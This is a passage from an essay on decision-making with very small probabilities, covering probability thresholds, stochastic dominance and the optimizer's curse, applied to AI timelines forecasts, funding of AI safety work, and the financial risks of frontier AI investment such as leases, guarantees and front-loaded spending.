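The rule gives no protection against fanaticism just above the threshold. If value has no ceiling, someone with Monton's threshold should give up any certain good for a 1 in 2 quadrillion chance of a large enough prize, but nothing for a chance half that size. Kosonen suggests that a vague threshold might soften this. It would remove the sudden jump, but the decision-maker would still have to accept some bets at very long odds.

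### How finely to divide the outcomes

Whether a probability falls below the threshold depends on how someone describes the outcomes. The fund in the first section has a 5% chance of success. If its analyst lists success on each of 1,000 possible days as a separate outcome, each has a 1 in 20,000 chance. Under Buffon's threshold, the fund should then ignore all of them and treat success as impossible.

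The natural fix is to merge outcomes that have the same utility, so that success counts as one outcome regardless of the day it happens. This works only if the outcomes are exactly equally good. Suppose a plain ticket pays $100 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. A fancy ticket also pays nothing on tails, but on heads it pays a random amount from $100.01 to $200.00, with every cent equally likely. The fancy ticket is better if the coin lands heads and no worse if it lands tails. But each of its 10,000 possible prizes has a 1 in 20,000 chance, which is below Buffon's threshold, so his rule makes the fancy ticket worthless and the plain one worth $50.

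Some people who ignore tiny probabilities still use them to break ties, so they can prefer a lottery ticket to nothing. That doesn't help here, because once the tiny chance is ignored, the choice is between $50 and nothing, and those options aren't tied.

Tail discounting helps. The decision-maker ranks outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the two ends, for example the worst and best 1 in 10,000. Splitting an outcome no longer makes it disappear, because its pieces stay next to each other in the ranking. The fancy ticket is then valued at about $75, the correct value.

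### Sequences of choices

Tail discounters are still open to money pumps of their own, which Kosonen regards as perhaps the hardest problem for every version of discounting. Combining gambles can push a probability below the threshold even when the probability in each gamble is well above it.

Suppose a man ignores chances below 1 in 10,000. He holds a silver ticket that pays $10,000 if a morning draw succeeds, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance. A gold ticket pays $10 million if both the morning draw and an afternoon draw succeed, and the afternoon draw has a 1 in 100 chance. Before the morning draw, he values the silver ticket at $10 and the gold ticket at nothing, because its 1 in 100,000 chance of paying is below his cutoff.

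A dealer says that if the morning draw succeeds, she will let him swap silver for gold at noon. By then the gold ticket would have a 1% chance of winning $10 million, so he would swap. He foresees this in the morning, when the offer seems to him to turn his $10 ticket into a worthless one. He pays the dealer $5 to withdraw the offer, although he could have kept the silver ticket for free by refusing the swap at noon.

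Staged research has the same structure as the gold ticket. Suppose a first trial has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, a second has a 1 in 100 chance, and the prize is $10 billion. A funder who works backwards finds that success in the first trial would be worth $100 million, so they should pay up to $100,000 for that trial. A funder who first multiplies the chances together gets 1 in 100,000 and, if they ignore chances that small, pays nothing. The method used for the three trials and a rule about the overall chance can give opposite answers about the same project.

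One escape Kosonen examines is resolute choice, which means making a plan at the start and following it even when it no longer looks best. The man would decide in the morning to keep silver and then refuse gold at noon. But at noon he can take a 1% chance of $10 million, and it is hard to see why a plan he made when the chance was smaller should bind him.

Others would keep the decision rule and question the probability. Peter Baumann argues that the more a mugger promises, the less likely he is to deliver, and that the probability should fall faster than the prize grows. Robin Hanson adds that when a story involves an enormous number of people, very few of them could decide what happens to all the rest, so you are unlikely to be one of those few. If they are right, raising the prize does not make a mugger's offer more attractive. Kosonen points out that Hanson's argument is weaker when the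 prize is a longer life for the person deciding, since it is not surprising that people have control over their own futures. Both arguments concern what to believe about strange promises, so neither helps someone who is sure of the odds.

### A million donors

Thresholds cause the most practical trouble when many people each make a small contribution. Suppose there is a 20% risk of a disaster that would kill all 8 billion people alive, and a million donors can each cut that risk by one in ten million. Together they would cut it from 20% to 10% and save 800 million lives on average, or 800 per donor. But one in ten million is far below Buffon's threshold, so by that rule each donor should ignore the effect and spend the money on something else. If each of them saves one person for certain instead, they save a million people and leave the risk at 20%.

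Kosonen describes a similar case, in which an asteroid is heading for Earth and many defence systems each have a tiny chance of stopping it. If every operator ignores that chance, the asteroid will almost certainly hit, although together the operators could almost certainly have stopped it.

Small risks add up too. If someone fires a gun into the air above a crowd of 50,000, each person may have only a 1 in 100,000 chance of being hit. Under Buffon's threshold, each of them could ignore that risk, even though the bullet has a 50% chance of hitting somebody. One person's risks also add up over time. At Buffon's daily rate, the 56-year-old who ignores his chance of dying each day is ignoring a 3.6% chance of dying within the year.

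The strength of this objection depends on the threshold. Under Monton's, all the million donors should count their contributions. The objection would apply only if each contribution cut the risk by less than 1 in 2 quadrillion, and it would then take more than 200 trillion contributions to cut the risk by ten points. No real campaign has close to that many donors, so a very low threshold largely avoids this problem, but it also allows nearly everything that made fanaticism look unreasonable.

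A discounter with a higher threshold could ask whether the whole group has a good chance of making a difference. On this view, each of the million donors should give. But someone operating the only asteroid defence system should do nothing, while an operator with the same chance of success should fire if many others are also trying. A person's obligations would then depend on the choices of people she may never affect. There is also no obvious way to decide who belongs to the group.

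Tail discounting handles the donors better. If possible futures are ranked from worst to best, the disaster takes up the worst 20%. A donor's contribution moves the edge of that block, far from the 1 in 10,000 ignored at either end, so it counts in full. By the same reasoning, though, a donor who values survival at 10¹⁶ future lives should give up a million certain lives to cut the risk by one in a billion. Tarsney concludes that tail discounting can be just as fanatical as expected value when the risk is neither very low nor very high. He says the same of bounded utility, because if the world will probably turn out very well anyway, a certain benefit would most likely go to a world already near the ceiling, where it counts for almost nothing.

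Tarsney's quantile discounting rules out these trades. It compares two options percentile by percentile, from the worst 1% of outcomes under each to the best. If the risky option is better over less than some threshold share of the range, and the safe option is better over a wide enough part of the rest, it favors the safe option. Saving one life for certain improves nearly every percentile, while cutting the risk improves only one ten-millionth of the range, so the donor should save the life.

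This is what most opponents of fanaticism want, but it again leads each of the million donors to ignore the disaster, and it produces the circular preferences in Tarsney's wheel example. Tail discounting avoids both problems by allowing trades that look fanatical. None of these versions of discounting both gives the million donors the right answer and rules out every trade that looks fanatical.

### Uncertainty about everything else

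Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, tries to draw the line without choosing a ceiling on value or a threshold for probability. He relies only on stochastic dominance, the test from Wilkinson's argument about the past that compares options by their chances of reaching each level of value. He lets a person choose any option that no other option beats on that test.

On its own, this rule is far too weak. It allows someone to choose a 51% chance of saving ten people over a 50% chance of saving a thousand, because the first option gives a slightly better chance of saving at least ten. But a person who cares how much value the world contains is also unsure about the value her choice doesn't affect, and this background uncertainty makes the rule much stricter.

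Suppose a person can either do nothing or take a gamble that saves two people if a coin lands heads and kills one if it lands tails. For any total amount of value the world might reach, the gamble lifts the world to that total if the coin lands heads and everything else falls short by up to two lives. It drops the world below that total if the coin lands tails and everything else exceeds it by less than one life. The range in which the gamble helps is twice as wide as the range in which it hurts. If the probabilities change slowly enough from one total to the next, the gamble gives a better chance of reaching any given total, and the person must take it.

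Even a little background uncertainty is enough to bring the threshold set by stochastic dominance close to the one set by expected value. Tarsney supposes that someone is 95% sure of the rest of the world's value to within 500 lives either way, which he considers far too confident. The probability curve he uses has a sharp peak and tails that fall off exponentially. If a gamble has a 50% chance of killing one person, its expected value is positive when the chance of saving two is above 25%. Stochastic dominance requires this person to take it when that chance is above 25.23%.

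The same curve gives a different result when we compare saving one person for certain with a smaller chance of saving many.

| Chance of success | People it must save to have the higher expected value | People it must save before she has to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 11 |
| 1% | 101 | 152 |
| Below about 0.6% | More than 1 divided by the chance | No number is enough |

She may still take a bet at worse odds than 0.6%, but she may also refuse it, however large the prize.

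The same reasoning applies to money. Tarsney gives the example of a young woman choosing a pension fund, who cares about her total wealth at 65 and doesn't know what her other assets will be worth. Similarly, if a company's other income is uncertain by $5 billion either way, with the same shape of curve, it must fund the three-trial project with the 9% chance of $2 billion. This holds even if the uncertainty is only about $1.2 billion either way. To be required to fund the version with the $2 quadrillion prize, the company would need other income that was uncertain by about $333 trillion either way, more than twice what the world produces in a year.

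Tarsney proves that both results are general. As background uncertainty grows, the rule's ranking of options approaches their ranking by expected value. But for any fixed amount of background uncertainty, if we keep raising the prize and lowering its probability by the same factor, the long shot eventually becomes optional. The rule therefore separates ordinary gambles from extreme ones without anyone having to pick a cut-off.

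However, this threshold depends on the background. Someone who counts animals and distant planets might be unsure of the background value by 500 billion lives either way. She would have to give up one certain life for a one-in-a-million chance of saving slightly over a million people, and only gambles with chances below about 1 in 170 billion would always be optional. Wilkinson uses this effect to argue for fanaticism, and Kosonen objects that on some backgrounds stochastic dominance requires fanatical choices. If the background followed an ordinary bell curve, whose tails fall off faster, she would never have to give up a certain life for a tiny chance of saving many. The results also assume that the background is independent of the gamble, so a company whose other income would collapse if the project failed can't rely on them.

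### From 10% to one in a trillion

Suppose a company can make a $10 million bet whose expected payoff is $20 million whatever the chance of winning. The prize is $200 million at a 10% chance, $2 billion at 1%, $20 trillion at one in a million and $20 quintillion at one in a trillion. The table shows what the company should do under each rule, using the figures from the examples above.

| Rule | 10% | 1% | One in a million | One in a trillion |
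|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value with no limit | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Utility with a ceiling, K = $1 trillion | Accept | Accept | Refuse | Refuse |
| Ignore chances below 1 in 10,000 | Accept | Accept | Refuse | Refuse |
| Ignore chances below 1 in 2 quadrillion | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Stochastic dominance, other income uncertain by $5 billion either way | Must accept | Must accept | May do either | May do either |

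With the ceiling on value, the company should stop accepting once the odds are worse than about 1 in 50,000. Under stochastic dominance, it may refuse once they are worse than about 1 in 130, or slightly under 1%.

No company will face the last column, because no prize is worth $20 quintillion, but a donor who counts future lives might. A ceiling on value is harder to defend in her case, and a probability threshold may lead her to ignore a contribution that would matter a lot alongside others. Stochastic dominance may require more or less of her depending on how uncertain she is about the rest of the universe. A company with good evidence of a 1% chance doesn't have to choose among these rules, because all of them lead it to accept.

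## How small the chance is, and whose chance counts

Many forecasters now think the chance of transformative AI is far above the 1% at which all of these rules agree. If they are right, the worry about betting on a remote possibility no longer applies, at least to the technology itself.

### The newest forecasts

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts for advanced AI much earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. All of them also think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive during 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. Either event would make transformative AI much more likely, though neither is quite the same thing, because transformative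 AI depends on what happens to the economy.

The group reached its date for the AI researcher by extending several recent trends and by running its own model.

| Method | When AI could replace the best human AI researchers |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's judgement about research in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the speed-up that staff report from using AI | Mid-2028 |
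| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the speed-up per point of benchmark score | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's own model, keeping only the runs that match the latest speed-up | February 2027 |

The agreement among the five rows is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods rely on data about one company, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The last row is also sensitive to its inputs. Its date moved later when the group also required the runs to match its estimate for May 2026.

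The largest influence on the new forecast was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, had spent eleven weeks with access to Anthropic's internal data. It concluded, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on the main benchmark index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

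METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3, and it gets only 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. The acceleration shows up clearly only when the data include the company's unreleased models, so an ordinary investor has to rely on evidence she can't see.

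Some experts think superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human, may arrive as soon as 2027, as Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’*. Early in 2026, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field for RAND, an American research organisation, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They found that estimated arrival dates had moved earlier in expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power, with the markets and models giving dates in the 2030s.

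The survey they cite gives much later dates. Its median respondent expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047, but full automation of labour only by 2116. But these answers date from 2023, and a year earlier the medians were 2060 and 2164. The 69-year gap between two such similar-sounding events also suggests that respondents reacted strongly to the wording. Sarma and colleagues report that framing the same question differently can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years.

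Their main complaint is that the field has almost no resolved forecasts to learn from. Chancellor could count the outcomes of nearly 11,000 drug programmes, but there are no past transitions to transformative AI to count. The nearest substitute is how well people have predicted smaller steps towards it.

That record is mixed, although recent forecasts have mostly been too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

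The AI Futures Project has been wrong in both directions. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened their forecast only slightly and expressed somewhat more confidence in it. A METR report followed less than three months later, and the group infers from it that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. Either the model was badly off or METR's estimate is too high.

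### What the sceptics dispute

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, sets out the dissent that is hardest to dismiss. Writing on 22 November, he accepts that AI is advancing quickly, and he cites the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a mathematician at Anthropic had just found with Claude. But he thinks AI may improve itself more slowly than the forecasts assume, its abilities may be more uneven, and the economy may take much longer to change. He counts the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and the psychologist Steven Pinker among those who share this kind of scepticism.

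One of Williams's reasons for doubt is that the forecasts should start with a low probability, before we look at the evidence, because they imply the largest and fastest transformation in history and most predictions of that kind have been false. This is a fair reason to ask for strong evidence, but it would also have counted against many things that AI has since done. Williams notes that in 2022 superforecasters gave only a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and an AI system did so in July 2025. He concedes that none of the sceptical arguments is decisive and that sceptics must allow for being wrong.

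Other evidence concerns how quickly businesses benefit from AI. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a collection of press reports relevant to AI predictions, includes an October report from Ars Technica on a study of AI coding agents. The agents produced more code but no more finished software, because people still had to review it all. The study provides little evidence about what the agents could do without human reviewers, but it shows that a large gain in ability can produce a small gain in output for a while.

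Profit is a separate matter. The same page links to a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections. Yet Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that revenue at the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. A company can grow very fast and still miss a projection that assumed faster growth, which is a serious problem if it has borrowed against that projection.

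Delay alone can make an investment unprofitable. At a discount rate of 10%, a $1 billion prize that arrives ten years later than planned is worth only $386 million on the planned date. A sceptic who accepts investors' estimate of the probability of transformative AI, but expects it ten years later, would therefore value the prize over 60% lower. Delay matters far more to a company with leases to pay than to a donor who wants AI to be safe whenever it comes.

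### Three probabilities

Even if transformative AI were certain to come, an investor would still need to know the chance that a particular company keeps the gains. Someone who wants to influence events would need to know the chance that a particular payment changes anything.

Suppose transformative AI has a 50% chance of arriving within the period an investor cares about. If it arrives, the company she is considering has a 10% chance of being the winner. If it wins, it has a 20% chance of keeping most of the value. Her chance of collecting is

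0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01

or 1%. These are long odds, but they are nothing like a Pascal's mugging. They are much worse, though, than the 12.9% chance of approval that Kellogg and colleagues gave an average drug project starting in the laboratory.

This figure depends less on the forecasts than on the guesses of 10% and 20%, which have had far less scrutiny. Replacing the 50% with either end of the AI Futures Project's range gives 0.7% or 1.3%, and even certainty that the technology will arrive would raise the result only to 2%. If all three figures could be wrong by a factor of two either way, the investor's chance could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 8%.

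The winning company can lose the value of its AI in several ways. Todd expects that fierce competition from open-source models will tend to keep prices below what the technology is worth to customers. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for training an AI that replaces researchers, and perhaps the trained model too. A government might also tax the profits heavily or take control of the company.

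The size of the stake still matters when the chance is 1%. A $10 million stake needs a $1 billion prize to break even, and a $100 billion stake needs a $10 trillion prize. A company with the capped utility from the earlier example should refuse the second bet, however large the prize.

The company's own decision depends on a smaller probability than the shareholder's. Suppose spending an extra $50 billion on data centres would raise its chance of winning from 10% to 12%. The chance that this money makes the difference is 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.2, or 0.2%, so the prize must be worth $25 trillion to justify the spending. A manager who used the overall 1% would think $5 trillion was enough.

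| Payer | Chance that matters | Figure in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Investor who buys existing shares | That the company keeps the gains | 1% |
| Company that spends $50 billion more | That the extra spending wins it the prize | 0.2% |
| One of a million donors who together cut a risk by ten points | That this donation prevents the disaster | 0.00001% |

An investor who buys shares from another shareholder may have no effect on the future of AI, but she still gets her share of the gains. A donor gets no such return and gives only to change the outcome, so a forecast of the outcome isn't enough for her to decide. Sarma and colleagues make a similar point about governments, which learn little from a 20% forecast unless they also know whether a given policy would change that probability.

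### What a share price can reveal

A share price reflects an average over possible outcomes, so we can't read the odds of transformative AI directly from the stock market, even though investors lose money when they misjudge them. If we ignore interest and investors' dislike of risk, each of these companies should be worth $100 billion today.

| Company | Possible outcomes | Average |
|---|---|---|
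| Steady | Certain to be worth $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Risky | 50% chance of $200 billion, otherwise nothing | $100 billion |
| Long shot | 0.1% chance of $100 trillion, otherwise nothing | $100 billion |

A company's price alone doesn't show whether investors are betting on a likely modest success or a 1-in-1,000 chance of a vast one. Investors might value an AI company highly because they expect chatbots to sell well, even if they think transformative AI is almost impossible. Others might expect chatbots to lose money and be paying for the small chance of transformative AI.

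Option prices are more informative, because an option's value depends on the spread of outcomes. An option to buy one of these companies outright later for $200 billion would be worth nothing for the steady or the risky company, but $99.8 billion for the long shot, nearly that company's full price.

Traders' prices for options on real shares allow a similar calculation. Suppose the right to buy a share at $300 costs $9.00 and the right to buy it at $310 costs $8.20. A trader who buys the first option and sells the second pays a net 80 cents, and collects $10 if the share ends above $310. If 80 cents is a fair price, the chance of the share ending above $310 is about 8%.

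Option prices are a poor guide to the odds of the outcomes that matter most here. Exchanges seldom list options that pay only if a company becomes a hundred times more valuable, and unlisted companies have no exchange-traded options. An option's price also depends on both the odds and how much people would value the money. If transformative AI made almost everyone rich, an extra dollar would be worth less to them, so traders would pay less for an option that pays out in that case than the odds suggest.

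Stock prices also leave out gains that shareholders can't collect. If competition passed nearly all the benefits of transformative AI to customers, AI companies might have modest valuations even if everyone expected the technology to arrive.

### Whether paying for AI safety is a Pascal's mugging

Critics sometimes describe work on AI safety as a Pascal's mugging, in which people give up money or careers because of a tiny chance of preventing an enormous disaster. Ozy Brennan replies in *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* that the people doing this work don't think the chance is tiny. They gave figures such as 10%, 20% or 50%, and sometimes 99%, when asked how likely humanity is to go extinct within a decade. None of them appealed to a one-in-a-sextillion chance multiplied by septillions of future lives.

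Brennan puts the chance at "maybe 1%" and notes that people reason about 1% chances all the time. Brennan also acknowledges that the sample is skewed, since someone who studies the evidence and concludes that extinction is near is likely to take a job trying to prevent it. People outside the field have given substantial figures too. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans*, describes a survey in which dozens of current and former officials put the risk of losing control of AI at 10% or more. Nearly half of those surveyed had worked in the US Defense Department or still did.

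But these are probabilities that the disaster will happen, not that one person can prevent it. A commenter on Brennan's essay who works in AI safety offers the critics a better version of their case, which is that a typical person can hardly influence the risk even if it is large. In the example of the man who wanted £2 for a pint, even if everyone agreed that the plague had a 50% chance of coming, Pascal would still have no good reason to think that buying him a drink would stop it.

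A high risk therefore doesn't settle the question on its own. A defender of AI safety spending also has to argue that the particular payment has a reasonable chance of helping. That chance varies greatly between people. Someone who advises a government or designs safety tests at a leading company probably has a much better chance than someone who gives $50.

Suppose the odds are about one in a million. People routinely pay to reduce risks of that size. A jet engine fails roughly once in 400,000 flight hours, yet airlines use aircraft that can fly on the remaining engine, and they train pilots in simulators for an engine failure at take-off. Any one training session almost certainly won't prevent a crash, but most passengers would still be alarmed to hear that their pilot had skipped it.

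Voting has the same structure. In a close election with 10 million voters, one vote might have a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the result. If the better government is worth $100 to each of 10 million people, the vote has an expected value of $100 in total. With 100 million voters, the chance is ten times smaller and the total benefit ten times larger, so the expected value is still $100. The size of the population determines both the chance and the benefit, so nobody has to invent a larger prize to make up for the smaller chance.

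These examples show that a one-in-a-million chance is not by itself a reason to refuse. If the chance is a hundred times smaller, a payment is worth a hundredth as much, and the payer can weigh that against the cost as usual. But the comparison with AI safety is weaker in two respects.

Nobody has records of how often a grant for AI safety research prevents a disaster, the way airlines have records of engine failures and election forecasters have past results. An estimate of one in a million might be too high by a factor of a thousand, and the donor would have no way to find out.

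The donor also can't be sure that her payment helps. Suppose she thinks a research grant has a 3 in a million chance of preventing a disaster and a 2 in a million chance of causing one, perhaps by speeding up a dangerous technology. The net benefit is 1 in a million. If the chance of harm is really 4 in a million, the grant makes things worse, and no experiment is likely to distinguish 2 from 4. Brennan argues that the problem is more extreme at odds of one in a sextillion, where all sorts of bizarre side effects become as likely as the intended effect.

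### Why the best-looking long shot is probably overrated

An investor or donor who compares many options tends to choose the one with the highest estimated value. That option is likely to be good, but its value is also likely to be overestimated, even if every estimate is honest. Brennan calls this the optimizer's curse.

Suppose a fund examines 100 projects that each cost $10 million and have a true expected payoff of $8 million. The fund should reject them all. Its analysts' errors average zero, with a standard deviation of $4 million. The best-looking project will then have an estimated payoff of about $18 million, so the fund will buy it and lose $2 million on average. With 1,000 projects, the best estimate would be about $21 million, so the fund would be more confident but would still lose $2 million on average.

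More careful estimates reduce the problem. If the errors had a standard deviation of $1 million, the best of 100 would appear to be worth about $10.5 million. Estimates for speculative projects have larger errors, so these projects are more likely to rank first because of an error in the estimate.

The standard correction pulls each estimate back towards the average for projects of its kind. If true payoffs and errors both follow bell curves, the corrected payoff is

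m + w(x − m), with w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here x is the estimate, m is the average payoff of such projects, τ is the standard deviation of their true payoffs and σ is the standard deviation of the estimate's error. The next table uses m = $5 million and τ = $3 million.

| Estimated payoff | Standard deviation of the error | Corrected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $1 million | $9.5 million |
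| $10 million | $5 million | $6.3 million |
| $100 million | $50 million | $5.3 million |
| $1 billion | $500 million | $5.04 million |

The well-measured $10 million project beats the speculative one that looks a hundred times better. In the last three rows, the error grows in proportion to the estimate, and a larger estimate adds less. This fits Brennan's remark that, under fairly reasonable assumptions, someone who never chooses speculative options does better than someone who sometimes does, however good those options look.

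The result depends heavily on assuming that true payoffs follow a bell curve, which makes a project worth $1 billion practically impossible from the start. Drug development doesn't fit that assumption, since one drug earned AbbVie nearly $200 billion. In fields where a few projects pay off enormously, a high estimate deserves more weight. AI investors can reasonably argue that new technologies follow this pattern, but they still need a record of similar projects to show how rare successes are.

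Errors can also make a probability too low. Suppose a model gives an event a one in a trillion chance, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model is wrong and the true chance is 1%. The overall chance is then about 1 in 100,000, ten million times the model's figure. The AI Futures Project's August model shows how quickly an event with a low stated probability can seem to have happened.

Doubt about a model therefore makes it hard to be sure that any chance is as low as one in a trillion, which weakens the case for ignoring it. That doubt doesn't help someone choose among long shots, because the model is just as likely to underestimate the chance that a payment does harm as the chance that it does good. Suppose an investor hears fifty pitches from AI companies, multiplies the estimated chances of transformative AI arriving, the company winning and the value being kept, and picks the company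 with the highest result. All three estimates for that company are probably too high.

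## Whether investment in frontier AI works like an option

An investor who suspects her estimates are too high can protect herself by investing a little at first and more only if the results are good. Defenders of spending on frontier AI often say it works this way, and some call a stake in an AI company an option.

### What investors and executives claim

The 2025 essay *Frontier AI Labs* presents the leading AI developers as a "call option" on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do nearly all mental work as well as people can. Most of the essay is about ordinary revenue. Its largest estimate starts with the roughly $8 trillion a year in wages paid for Western service jobs that AI will affect. If AI replaced a fifth of that work and its sellers kept a fifth of the savings, they would earn $320 billion a year. Gains from AGI, robots and new devices would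 be additional, and the essay suggests that a winning lab could return 10 to 100 times an investor's money.

Executives put more weight on what they would lose by building too little. In September 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but that the risk of moving too slowly was higher. On Meta's earnings call the next month, he said the company would build early to be ready for the most optimistic case. He said that if superintelligence took longer, Meta would use the spare computers in its existing business and, at worst, slow its building until it needed all the computers it had.

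Steve Kaplan's view that the balance of risk and return is "extremely favorable" relies on high expected benefits, so it could be right even if companies had no flexibility. Zuckerberg's argument depends on the flexibility to redirect the computers and slow down. The five conditions for option value are therefore a more direct test of his argument than of Kaplan's.

### Losses beyond the stake

The holder of an option can lose only what she paid for it. The same is true of a shareholder in Meta, because nobody can make her pay the company's debts. But Meta has promised much more than it has spent so far.

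Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reports US Federal Reserve figures for Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. The companies have signed more than $1 trillion of leases that haven't started yet and taken on more than $2 trillion of guarantees and take-or-pay contracts. A take-or-pay contract obliges a buyer to pay for a minimum amount whether or not it uses it. The companies should also have over $800 billion of ordinary debt by the end of the year.

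The $3 trillion is a maximum, and the Federal Reserve warns against comparing it directly with debt. The companies may never have to pay out on some of the guarantees, and the other payments are spread over many years. If the companies paid the full $3 trillion in equal instalments over 15 years, the payments would be worth about $1.5 trillion today at a discount rate of 10%.

A lease doesn't break the first condition, but it raises the stake from the rent the company has paid to all the rent it has promised. A guarantee is worse. Suppose a chip maker sells $10 billion of chips to a small AI company, which borrows most of the price and offers the chips as security. The chip maker promises the lender that the chips will be worth at least $4 billion in three years. If they are worth $5 billion, the chip maker pays nothing, but if they are worth $1 billion, it pays $3 billion.

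In financial terms, the chip maker has sold the lender an option. It gets a little extra business now but takes a large loss in the bad case, the opposite of an option holder's position. It would also have to pay when chips were cheap and its own sales were probably falling. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve found that makers of AI chips often give guarantees like this. Some also buy shares in their customers, so a downturn could cost them far more than the liabilities on their balance sheets suggest.

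Harm to people outside the company could make the losses larger still, and that matters most when companies are racing.

### Paying before the results arrive

Over the past decade, AI development has looked a lot like a staged programme. Developers trained small language models before large ones, and investors paid for each more expensive generation after seeing the last one work. Option theory recommends putting the expensive stages last. Goldman Sachs forecasts, as reported by the Clark Center Forum, that AI investment in the United States will keep rising, from 1.8% of GDP in 2026 to 2.5% in 2027 and 2.8% in 2028.

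But companies now sign for the later stages before they have seen the results of the earlier ones. The $3 trillion they have promised equals about three years of worldwide AI investment at the 2026 rate. If a data centre opens two years after a company signs for it, and a major new model comes out every six months, four generations of models will appear before the computers are running. The company will learn a great deal from those models, but it will already have committed itself.

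Suppose the drug company in the three-trial example, with its 9% chance of $2 billion, now has to pay $152 million of the $190 million total before the first result, perhaps because it must reserve laboratories and staff for every trial in advance. It pays the other $38 million only after two successes, which happen 15% of the time. Its expected cost is 152 + 0.15 × 38, or $157.7 million, and the project's value falls from $132.5 million to $22.3 million.

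| Plan | Paid before the first result | Expected cost | Value | Smallest prize that breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for each trial only after the last one succeeds | 10 | 47.5 | 132.5 | 528 |
| Pay 152 at the start and 38 after two successes | 152 | 157.7 | 22.3 | 1,752 |
| Commit to everything at the start | 190 | 190 | −10 | 2,111 |

The project is still worth funding, but it has lost most of its protection against mistakes. If each of the three probabilities is a tenth lower than the company believes, the front-loaded project loses 25 on average, while the staged one is still worth about 90. Before, half of all attempts ended with a loss of only 10. Now 85 attempts in 100 cost the company 152. (The 80% share is an illustration, since no AI company publishes the equivalent figure.)

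The results also have to be informative. A new model can show that more computing power produces a more capable system, but the company needs to know whether customers will pay enough for it. Sales figures would normally show this, but Boris Vujčić, vice-president of the European Central Bank, warns in the bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that circular financing is making real demand hard to gauge. If a chip maker invests $1 billion in an AI company that then spends the money on chips, the chip maker records $1 billion of sales even though no outside customer has paid for anything.

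Investors can stage their funding more easily in a small firm. Kurz, Stricker and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Valuation When AI Shapes the Business Model*, describe a Swiss start-up that sells AI software for energy trading and wants to raise 15 million Swiss francs. Its investors would provide 1.5 million at first and the other 13.5 million only if two trial customers had become paying ones by the sixth month, which is the result that matters most to them.

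### Whether a company can stop

Zuckerberg's plan to slow down if superintelligence is late would save money that Meta has not yet committed. Meta would still be bound by the leases and contracts it has already signed, so it could stop growing much more easily than it could shrink, as could any company in this position.

It could try to sell or rent out what it has built, but chips lose value quickly. Suppose a company buys chips for $100 million and their resale price falls by 40% a year. After three years they are worth about $22 million. If the company borrowed $80 million to buy them and repays it evenly over five years, it still owes $32 million then, so selling the chips would not repay the loan. Feeley (2026), in *The Next Fannie Mae Is Made of GPUs*, makes this gap between resale value and debt his main objection to lending against chips.

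The buildings and their power connections should hold their value longer than the chips inside them, because a new owner can install newer chips. Reserving land and electricity early is therefore much closer to buying an option than buying this year's chips is, since the chips wear out while the company keeps its options open.

A company must also be willing to stop. The 2025 essay counts custom chips, consumer devices and robots as part of the upside it expects from AI labs. Each might become a good business, but each also makes it harder to tell when to give up, the problem that Adner and Levinthal saw in research. A clear rule set in advance would help. For instance, a board could decide to sign no new leases if revenue is below a stated figure on a stated date.

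### Who would take the loss

The fifth condition is that whoever decides to continue should bear the cost. The largest companies mostly met this condition while they paid for AI out of profits, but they are now borrowing much more. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half of the money coming from outside the companies, mostly as debt.

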